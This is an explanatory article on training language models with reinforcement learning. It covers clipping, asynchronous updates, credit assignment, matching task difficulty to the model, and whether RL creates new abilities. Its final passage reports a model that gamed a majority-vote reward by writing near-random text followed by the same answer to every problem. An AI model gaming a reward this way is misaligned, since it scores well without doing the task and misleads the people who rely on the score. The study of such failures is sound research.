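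An attempt's advantage goes out of date as the model changes. Suppose an attempt earned partial credit of 0.5 when the average was 0.25, for an advantage of +0.25. If the model now averages 0.75 on the task, the attempt is below average, but training on the old advantage would still make it more likely. The policy gradient is also an average over what the current model does, and old attempts over-represent things it has stopped doing.

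Because generating attempts is slow, most training uses attempts from a slightly older version of the model. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model after each batch, so the model had changed 15 times before it trained on the last one.

An importance ratio corrects for part of this change. It compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that wrote it:

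$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

A token that had a 20% chance when the model wrote it and has a 30% chance now gets a ratio of 1.5, so it counts one and a half times as much. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an attempt, but that product can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of just 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and that one attempt would dominate the update. Most developers therefore apply the ratio to each token separately, which is less exact but much more stable.

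They also limit how far one batch can move a token's probability. With advantage $A$ and limit $\varepsilon$, PPO and GRPO maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose the token had a 20% chance and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. In a successful attempt, training stops pushing its probability up at 24%. In a failed attempt, it stops pushing down at 16%.

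The best limit is hard to predict. For R1's first stage, DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which let a token become up to 11 times as likely and removed the lower limit. They found that smaller values stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while larger ones could make training unstable.

### Generating attempts while training

The safest schedule is to generate attempts, stop, update the model and start again. But coding attempts can take ten minutes or longer, and the computers that update the model sit idle until the attempts finish. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks ran the model for Cursor during training, estimated in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this schedule wastes half the available computing capacity.

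Composer 2's training was asynchronous. One group of computers kept generating attempts while another kept updating the model, so by the time training used an attempt, the version that produced it might be several versions behind the current model. Dzhulgakov thought using these older attempts might reduce learning by a few percent, far less than it saved in computing time.

The weights can even change during an attempt. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) briefly paused generation after every update, loaded the new weights, and resumed from the same word, so the early part of a long attempt came from an older version of the model than the later part. A model with 7 billion weights, trained this way on mathematics problems, reached the same average reward about twice as fast as with the stop-and-start schedule, which was run with the largest number of updates per batch that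 kept training stable.

Composer 2 uses the same technique on a much larger model. A training step took five to fifteen minutes and produced about a terabyte of weights, which had to reach clusters in the United States and Europe. The weights changed little from one version to the next, so the Cursor team sent only the changes, which compressed to a few gigabytes. Each cluster paused for only about 30 seconds to load the new version.

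The programs that generate text and those that train the model can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical, because they add numbers in different orders and so make different rounding errors. Composer 2 passes each token through a few specialised parts of its network, known as experts, and a tiny rounding error can change which experts it uses. Training might then adjust an expert that wasn't used to generate the token. To prevent this, the generating computers record which experts they used, and the training computers use the same ones. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) recommends storing the original token probabilities too, because recalculating them later may give different values.

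Developers also have to limit how old the attempts become. In controlled experiments on mathematics, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing older attempts slowed early learning. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes discarding an attempt if too many versions of the model contributed to it. According to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), doubling the delay between weight updates roughly halves the largest learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at which training remains stable. Letting attempts get much older can therefore slow learning enough to cancel the time saved.

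Group comparison adds to the delay. If seven attempts at a task finish in five minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the first seven have to wait while the model continues to be updated. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by making only one attempt per task. For a baseline, it went back to PPO's approach of using a second model to predict the final reward. This value model was trained in advance and then updated twice for every update of the main model.

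Hou and colleagues also changed the clipping. The usual formula doesn't limit the update when a token in a failed attempt has become more likely since the model wrote it, so a token that is now ten times as likely has its probability pushed down ten times as hard. Hou and colleagues instead ignored every token whose current probability, divided by its original probability, fell outside a set range, which was 0.2 to 4 for coding.

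Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO on the 2025 AIME came from the new clipping, which treats old tokens more strictly, and a smaller part came from giving up groups. Ordinary GRPO reached 84.2% before training collapsed after about 160 steps, GRPO with the new clipping reached 93.5%, and the full method reached 97.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the untrained model scored 23.0%, GRPO with the new clipping 27.0%, and the full method 29.8%. The Chinese company Z.AI used the full method to train GLM-5.2.

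### One reward for hundreds of actions

In AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, Lee Robinson of Cursor describes attempts with hundreds of tool calls and up to millions of tokens. A single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which actions contributed to it, a problem known as credit assignment.

Comparing attempts solves part of this problem. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and all eight begin by opening the same irrelevant file. The two successes push the model towards opening it with a total weight of $2\times0.75=1.5$, and the six failures push it away with $6\times0.25=1.5$, so the effects cancel. If only the two successful attempts had opened the file with the fault, the total weight on that action would have been +1.5. In longer attempts, the same action rarely follows the same history, so the cancellation is less complete and training needs more attempts.

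A value model can give more specific credit. If it predicts a 30% chance of success before a command and 60% after the command's output, the command gets credit for the difference. These predictions have to be accurate, which is hard when success depends on something that happens a hundred actions later.

Long attempts can also exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can use at once. Composer 2's window holds 200,000 tokens, far fewer than some attempts contain. Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* describes how the model learns to continue past this limit. When the text reaches a set length, the program prompts the model to summarise its work. The model thinks about what to keep, writes a summary, and continues from that summary and a few stored details, such as the remaining items on its plan. This can happen several times in one attempt.

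The final reward applies to all the text the model wrote, including the summaries, so nobody has to write rules for a good summary. Suppose the model discovers that a test fails only when two users log in at once. If its summary records this and the attempt succeeds, training makes similar summaries more likely. Training makes leaving it out less likely when the model then wastes the rest of the attempt looking for the cause again.

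Cassano and Rush compared this method with a carefully written summarising prompt thousands of tokens long. On difficult tasks from Cursor's own benchmark, the trained summaries halved the errors caused by shortening the text and used a fifth as many tokens. In one case, an early version of the model worked for 170 turns to make the video game Doom run on an unfamiliar simulated processor, and summarised more than 100,000 tokens of work in about 1,000.

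Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, measured how much the summaries matter by keeping the same coding model and changing the model that wrote the summaries. The coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then trained two models on coding and summarising together. The larger one's score rose from 59.8% to 66.4%, although part of this gain came from ordinary coding practice.

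A shared reward can still penalize a good summary for a mistake the model makes much later, or reinforce a poor one because the model happened to recover. *RECAP* (2026) therefore adds a separate training signal that evaluates the effect of each summary directly. The extra signal could speed up learning, but it is also another score that might reward the wrong thing.

### When filtered examples are enough

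*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the same mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on three tests. The plain policy gradient used rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Filtered successes | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtered successes with ratios and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
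| Plain policy gradient | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Filtering came surprisingly close to GRPO. On the smaller model, the plain policy gradient did worse than either version of filtering, so using failures is not always better than ignoring them. Much of the harm came from tasks where every attempt failed. GRPO's baseline removes these tasks from the update. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, but rewards in this experiment were only right or wrong, so the problem that concerned the Cursor team could not arise.

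The filtered model improved faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Training only on successes quickly made the model's answers less varied, so it tried fewer new approaches. Both models were small and their answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the gap may differ for agents that take hundreds of actions. Another drawback of filtering in long attempts is that it copies everything in a success, including the irrelevant file that group comparison would have cancelled out.

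Training on filtered examples makes sense when a developer needs a quick start, wants to inspect the data before training, or has good attempts from a stronger model. Singh and colleagues found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. With filtering, generation and training also don't have to be kept synchronised.

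Reinforcement learning is worth its extra complexity when the grader is reliable enough to score many thousands of attempts without supervision and the developer can afford to keep generating new ones. Composer 2 had a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before its long reinforcement learning run. DeepSeek-AI alternated between the two methods when training R1.

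## Matching task difficulty to a model that keeps improving

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. The rewards then don't change the model, although the attempts take as much compute as any others. The same problem occurs with a value model. Once it correctly predicts that the model will always fail a task, another failure is no worse than expected, so its advantage is also zero.

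### The chance of a mixed group

With pass-or-fail rewards, a group is useful only if it is mixed, meaning that it contains at least one success and one failure. If $p$ is the pass rate, all $G$ attempts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is therefore

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

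| Pass rate | Mixed group with 8 attempts | Mixed group with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

A task that the model almost always solves produces as few mixed groups as one that it almost always fails.

Making 64 attempts at a task instead of eight produces mixed groups for many more hard tasks, but it takes eight times as much compute. When $p$ is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly $Gp$, so doubling the attempts doubles both the chance and the compute. At a pass rate of 2%, a success takes about 50 attempts on average, however the developer groups them. The developer could instead split the same 64 attempts into eight groups of eight on tasks with a 25% pass rate, and about seven of those groups would be mixed. The hard task is worth the extra compute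 only if the model learns something from it that it wouldn't learn from the easier ones.

This may explain why the model in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) learned at almost the same rate when the number of attempts per task varied from 8 to 32, with fewer tasks at higher counts to keep the total number of attempts constant. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), more attempts per task made uniform groups 17% less common in a very large model, but this saves compute only if the extra attempts take less compute than the attempts they keep from being wasted.

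A developer can also give extra attempts only to the tasks that need them. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforce-Ada* that many tasks look hopeless only because each gets so few attempts. The small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems on one attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256. In one version of their method, the model keeps attempting a problem until it has enough successes, then moves on. With the same total number of attempts, models trained with the method learned up to twice as fast as those trained with GRPO. Answers to mathematics problems are fairly quick to generate, but an agent's attempts take much longer, so a long search for one success is harder to justify.

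### How a pool of tasks ages

The next table follows four invented tasks through a training run with groups of eight. Each cell gives the pass rate, then the chance of a mixed group.

| Task | Start | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in a letter | 95%, 34% | 99%, 8% | 99.9%, 1% |
| Fix a simple bug | 50%, 99% | 90%, 57% | 99%, 8% |
| Reconcile two spreadsheets | 5%, 34% | 40%, 98% | 90%, 57% |
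| Move a program to a new database | 0.1%, 1% | 2%, 15% | 30%, 94% |

At the start, the database task is almost useless, and a developer who ran the model on it a few dozen times would probably conclude that it was impossible. But the model gradually learns to solve it by practicing related tasks, and late in the run it is the most useful task in the pool. A stronger model can therefore get usable data from tasks its predecessor could not learn from. By then, the spelling and bug tasks are no longer useful. If training continues until all four pass rates exceed 99%, fewer than one group in twelve will be mixed, and the developer will need new tasks.

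Real training runs follow a similar pattern. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) reports that groups with no successes are very common early in training, and that groups with no failures become more common as the model improves. In *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the share of problems that the model solved on every attempt rose throughout the run.

Tasks do not always get steadily easier as a model trains. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) followed the same 1,495 school mathematics problems through a training run, repeatedly estimating the pass rate on each problem from 32 attempts. The overall ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable, but many problems moved into or out of a given range of difficulty, and some became harder again after getting easier. A list of medium-difficulty tasks made before training therefore goes out of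 date.

The developer of a strong model may have to discard most of the available tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection started with several million tasks for its model Beam and kept nearly one million of the hardest and best made. Public task collections were valuable earlier in development but needed extensive filtering once the model was stronger. Reflection introduced a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through reinforcement learning. Beam's score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, rose from 35% shortly before this change to 41% at the end of the run. The model had also trained for longer by then, so the harder tasks may not account for the whole gain.

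### Dropping uniform groups

The simplest remedy is to generate more groups than the update needs and discard the uniform ones, in which all attempts succeed or all fail. The DAPO system makes 16 attempts at each problem and continues with new problems until it has a full batch of 512 mixed groups. If 40% of groups are mixed, this takes about 1,280 groups. The benefit comes from replacing the uniform groups, since they contribute nothing to the update. Without replacements, a batch of 512 would contain only about 205 useful groups, and the update would be noisier.

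Adding this change to four earlier ones raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. Total training time hardly changed because the model needed fewer training steps, and because most of the time in each step was spent waiting for a few very long answers. In asynchronous training, such as Cursor's, the computers don't sit idle during that wait, so extra attempts use capacity that could have gone to other work.

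*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that leaving uniform groups out of the batch, even without replacing them, raised the performance at which training levelled off. Permanently retiring any problem with a pass rate of at least 90% also raised it. But removing any single component from the finished recipe made only a small difference, mostly to efficiency, so these filters probably do more to save compute than to raise the model's eventual ability.

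*Prompt replay* (2026) supports this interpretation. Its method reuses problems that recently gave informative groups. This greatly reduced the number of uniform groups and sped up the model's early improvement, but the model trained without replay eventually caught up.

### Estimating pass rates in advance

Dropping a group does not recover the compute already used on its attempts. A developer can instead test each task before training and leave out the unsuitable ones. Before every stage of training, *LiteResearcher* (2026) has its search agent attempt each question eight times and keeps the questions with one to seven successes. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) avoids some attempts by ending each question's test as soon as the result is clear. For example, if the rule requires at least one success, the test can end at the first success. The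 paper also filters the remaining questions again with later versions of the model.

The repetition matters because a developer who tested once and deleted the tasks the model failed would lose about two thirds of the tasks with a true pass rate of 5%, including many that the model could soon have learned.

Developers disagree about which pass rates a task should have to be used in training. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum of about 2–3%. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that some of the unsolved ones would become learnable during training. The same person suggested discarding tasks once they reached about 70%. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on problems where at least half of the attempts fail, and permanently removes those with a pass rate above 80%. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples tasks evenly across pass rates between 0% and 80%.

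Training on the tasks that are most informative now, which the formula puts at a 50% success rate, doesn't necessarily produce the best model later. Li and colleagues tested this on school mathematics. One model trained only on problems that were of medium difficulty for it at the time, and scored 64.5% on the test. Another started with easy problems and moved through medium ones to moderately hard ones, and scored 65.9%. When the second model moved on to the hardest problems, its score fell to 64.1%. These scores are averages over three runs and differ only slightly, so they are better evidence against always staying at medium difficulty than for any particular schedule.

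The best range of pass rates also depends on what the developer wants to improve. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three ranges for training on tasks with written criteria. The 20–50% range gave the best scores on difficult general requests and creative writing, but 40–60% did best on legal questions. The hardest range, 10–30%, did worst on the first two tests, but it contained only 3,500 examples, compared with about 8,000 in the others, so difficulty may not have been the cause.

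Tasks with a 0% success rate need separate treatment, because they may be too hard for now or impossible. One option is to help the model produce a first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them, up to a limit of 256. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond this limit, then used GRPO on a wider selection and measured the problems' difficulty again. On average, the share of test problems that the models could solve at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly.

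### Adjusting the tasks themselves

These methods all choose from existing tasks, so they can't help once the pool has no tasks of suitable difficulty left. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, avoided this limit by building 400 environments that generate new problems at any chosen difficulty. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher difficulty means a longer list of numbers. Other environments generate Sudoku puzzles, integrals and problems adapted from programming contests.

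Each environment starts at level 0, and a program tracks the model's accuracy at the highest level reached. The program adds the next level if accuracy is at least 90% after enough attempts. It also removes the lowest level when the range of levels becomes too wide. Each environment has its own range, so a model can be sorting long lists while still working on the simplest integrals.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication. When the range covered only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered both and the share of mixed groups fell to zero. When it ran from 0 to 100, the model never ran out of problems, but most were too hard and it learned slowly. The right fixed range between these extremes differs between environments. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Fixed ranges of 0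 to 20 covered all of these levels but gave worse results than adjustable ones.

They then continued training a small model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while more of the original training raised it by only 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing. The environments added new kinds of problem as well as adjustable difficulty, so the fixed-range experiments are better evidence for adjusting the difficulty. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same environments in one of the four reinforcement learning stages of a released model.

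Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is harder to control in creative writing and research. Lengthening a list of numbers is an easy way to make a task harder, but it is much less clear how to make a request for a condolence letter 10% harder.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, had a language model rewrite existing command-line tasks, which can work for less regular material. They first measured the pass rate of each original task. A program then chose whether to make the task harder, easier or simply different, and whether to stay with the same skill or move to a related one. It assumed that a harder version with the same skill would lower the pass rate by 25 percentage points and an easier one would raise it by 25. If $\tilde p$ is the predicted pass rate, each option received the score

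$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde p-0.5)^2}{2\times0.2^2}\right),$$

which is highest at 50%. A task with an 80% pass rate would score 0.32 if its difficulty stayed the same and 0.97 if a harder version brought it to 55%, so the program would choose the harder version. The language model then rewrote the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together. Wu and colleagues kept the new task only if the reference solution passed.

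They trained the same 35-billion-weight model on 100 tasks from each of four methods. The table shows its success rates on two command-line benchmarks.

| Training tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Close variations on the originals | 43.2% | 24.1% |
| New tasks in the same field | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| More complex versions | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Difficulty chosen for each task | 49.2% | 29.4% |

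Most of the gain over the untrained model came from having suitable training tasks at all, since choosing their difficulty added only 2.4 and 2.1 points over the best alternative. Wu and colleagues didn't test their method without the selection step. They also assumed the 25-point shifts, so a rewritten task may have been far from 50%.

### Why difficulty selection can favour broken tasks

If an instruction has two equally sensible readings and the grader accepts only one, a capable model will pass about half the time, which makes the task's difficulty look ideal. But the pass rate will stay near 50% however much the model improves, instead of rising as it would on a good task.

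Suppose a pool of 1,000 tasks contains 50 like this. Of the 950 sound tasks, the model always solves or always fails 650, and the other 300 give mixed results. Dropping those 650 leaves 350 tasks, so the broken share rises from 5% to 14%. If the model then masters 200 of the remaining sound tasks and they aren't replaced, a third of the tasks left are broken.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) shows experimentally how grading errors weaken the filter. With an accurate grader, 22% of groups were mixed at the end of training. This rose to 50% with random grading errors at a rate of 5%, and to 69% at a rate of 15%, because the errors made groups look mixed when all their attempts deserved the same grade. The model's final accuracy hardly changed, but these errors were random and did not reward any particular loophole.

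A very low pass rate can also be a sign of a broken task, such as one that relies on an unreachable website or sets too strict a memory limit. Reflection had model judges examine groups of attempts with no successes to determine whether the task was difficult or had a fault in its instructions, environment or grader. They also looked for nearly identical solutions that had received different scores, which could expose some of the broken tasks with intermediate pass rates.

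### Keeping the mix close to user demand

Even if every task works, choosing tasks by difficulty changes what the model practises. In the next example, a developer matches the tasks to user demand, then drops any group of eight attempts at a task that all get the same score.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Share of training after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
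| Short edits to text | 50% | 97% | 22% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets | 30% | 60% | 98% | 57% |
| Long coding jobs | 20% | 10% | 57% | 22% |

Edits make up half of users' requests but now receive only a fifth of the training. This is partly sensible because, out of every 100 requests, the model fails 1.5 edits, 12 spreadsheet tasks and 18 coding jobs, so it has much more to gain from practicing the other two. But the extra practice goes mainly to spreadsheets, although coding causes more failures. The 97% pass rate on edits may also mean only that the grader accepts mediocre work. Rules that retire tasks permanently can even remove nearly all practice on a common kind of request.

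Giving hard tasks more attempts also changes how much each task counts in training. Xiong and colleagues' method aims to raise the average logarithm of the pass rate, so an improvement from 2% to 3% counts as much as one from 40% to 60%. Users would notice the second improvement far more if both tasks were equally common.

A developer can preserve the mix of requests by first fixing the share of each kind, then selecting by difficulty within each kind. In the example, 100 useful groups would have to include 50 for edits, 30 for spreadsheets and 20 for coding jobs. Getting them takes about 297 groups in total, compared with 193 when the developer accepts whatever mix the difficulty filter leaves. The developer could avoid many of the extra groups by writing harder editing tasks, such as shortening a contract clause without changing its meaning.

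*UI-Mate* (2026), a report on a model that operates computer programs through their screens, describes a less rigid version. Part of each training round follows the original distribution of applications. The rest goes to applications where the model's recent success rate is well below its average, favoring tasks whose recent groups of attempts included both successes and failures. A cap keeps any one application from taking up too much of the training. If the model has no clear weakness, the whole round follows the original distribution. For a general assistant, the original distribution should come from user demand, since the available tasks may already be unrepresentative.

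Retired tasks also need occasional retesting. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* assumes that an easy problem usually stays easy, but some of the problems that Li and colleagues tracked became harder again. A neglected skill doesn't always decline. Beam trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of its run, and its scores on software benchmarks didn't fall. Still, retesting takes little compute, since eight attempts at each of 100 retired tasks, drawn from every kind of request, come to only 800 attempts. If the pass rate has fallen for one kind of request, such as short edits, the developer can put those tasks back into training.

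## How far a model can improve on its own attempts

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a solution that the model produces at least once. Researchers disagree about how much this limits what the model can learn. Some think that training only raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce, while others have found signs that it builds new abilities.

### One attempt or many

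Both sides usually measure ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $s$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k.$$

A model's score on a set of tasks is its average success rate across them. Suppose a model solves tasks A and B 5% of the time each. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts at each task | Average success before training | Average success after training |
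|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

Someone who sends a request once is far better off with the trained model, but a programmer who can run 100 attempts through reliable tests and keep one that passes would prefer the untrained model. The loss of B also limits further training, because the trained model no longer produces any successes at B to learn from.

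Pass@k can exaggerate ability when lucky guesses are common. Random guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@16 of 99%.

### Evidence that training makes existing solutions more frequent

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the pattern in the table across mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

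Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the school mathematics questions that the models rarely solved. The starting model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Programming tasks showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

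They also found that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. This check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions to each from the trained model, but other evidence supports the finding. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Karan and Du matched the results of reinforcement learning without training the starting model, by resampling its answers according to the probability it assigned them.

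*What Broke & Why* reports a smaller test on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The starting model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. The result is a reasonable basis for that decision, but 30 problems are too few to support a general rule.

### How training reduces variety

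The narrowing happens partly because reinforcement learning favours whichever correct method is already common. Suppose a model solves a task by one method in 20% of attempts, by another in 5%, and fails in the rest. The average reward is 0.25, so every success has an advantage of 0.75. But the common method appears four times as often, so the total push towards it is $0.20\times0.75=0.15$, compared with $0.05\times0.75=0.0375$ for the rare one. The common method's lead grows even though both methods earn the same reward. In a group of eight attempts, the rare method has a 66% chance of not appearing.

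This does no harm on that task, but the model may stop solving another task where only the rare method works, as happened with B.

Yue and colleagues tested whether lost variety fully explained why the trained model's pass@k was lower than the starting model's. They made the trained model's choice of words more random until its output was as varied as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight also helped a little but didn't close the gap.

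### Longer training and real software work

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. The ProRL project (2025) trained for longer on more varied tasks. It also periodically reset the reference model, the version that training penalises the model for drifting too far from. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the ProRL researchers argued that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model had not solved even after many attempts.

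Such a result shows that training made solutions available in practice, but it can't show that they were absent before. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. Most models' pre-training text is also too large and poorly documented to rule out that it contained similar solutions.

In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which covers a model released as a product, the average score and the best-of-$k$ score (the best result among $k$ attempts) both rose throughout reinforcement learning, on a separate test set and on tasks from Cursor's benchmark. The Cursor team concludes that training widened the range of problems the model could solve and also made it find solutions it could already reach more often.

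The result shows that training can raise the average score without lowering best-of-k. But best-of-k can rise even if the model gains no new ability. If training raises a task's pass rate from 0.5% to 20%, pass@16 rises from 8% to 97%, although the starting model could already solve the task. Cursor's tasks also differ from those of Yue and colleagues, who suggested that interacting with an environment over many steps might produce experience that single answers don't. No experiment has isolated the effect of this difference by training the same model both ways.

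### Experiments that control what the model has seen

Researchers have trained small models from scratch on data they know completely to find out what reinforcement learning adds. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used artificial word problems requiring 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. They pre-trained a model with 100 million weights on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

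On problems of familiar length, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on longer ones, by up to 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not have this effect.

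Zhang and colleagues then changed the setting of the stories, for example from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to the new setting when it made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data. It succeeded when the share was 1%, even though the pre-training examples in that setting had only two operations each. These results help to reconcile the two sides, because Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, and so were less likely to see new abilities.

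Abdulsalam and colleagues also observed how a new method developed. Their model learned rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, and had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. The ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems was too long to fit. The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

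The model did so by combining steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a". A program checked every replacement, so Abdulsalam and colleagues could distinguish valid shortcuts like this one from invalid ones that happened to reach the right answer. Training the model to copy only its successful attempts, including any mistakes in them, led to many more invalid shortcuts than reinforcement learning did.

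The experiment was repeated with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. Training started with short examples of single steps, followed by reinforcement learning. The model was then tested on 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

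This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a method that the starting model practically never used. But the problems were hard partly because of the limit on length. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved some of them one step at a time, so it may have learned only a shorter procedure for a familiar kind of problem.

The new methods also depended on pre-training. Abdulsalam and colleagues' models never developed the shortcuts reliably when their pre-training data rarely included several reductions in a row. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained on examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that could solve each part but had not been trained on combined examples did not improve at all. However, an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement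 learning could teach a model to combine skills, so it remains unclear how many combined examples a model needs to start with.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained chess models on human games and then on puzzles with one best move at each step. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The share of puzzles that the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) hardly changed.

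The 5% threshold is lenient, since a move with a 4% chance turns up in about half of all sets of 16 attempts. The chess results are therefore weaker evidence of new ability than the string puzzle results, but they do show why an average can hide real discoveries. Shen and colleagues also found that models that made better predictions after pre-training had higher puzzle scores after reinforcement learning.

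These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can combine skills into new methods if the model already has those skills and occasionally succeeds. Developers can use other kinds of training to add missing skills. The Cursor team trained its starting model on more code before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's written solutions raised pass@k for every $k$ they tested.

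### Learning without correct answers

The methods described so far assume that someone supplies the tasks and a way to check the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1.

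Training a model toward its most common answer can work because its mistakes often differ from one another. If 40% of attempts give the correct answer and the other 60% are spread over six wrong ones, the correct answer will almost always win the vote. But if half of the attempts make the same mistake and only 30% are correct, training reinforces the mistake.

On two collections of problems, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. On a third, its test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while its reward rose sharply. It had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because all 32 attempts at a problem agree. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but a developer needs a few problems with known answers to see when to stop.

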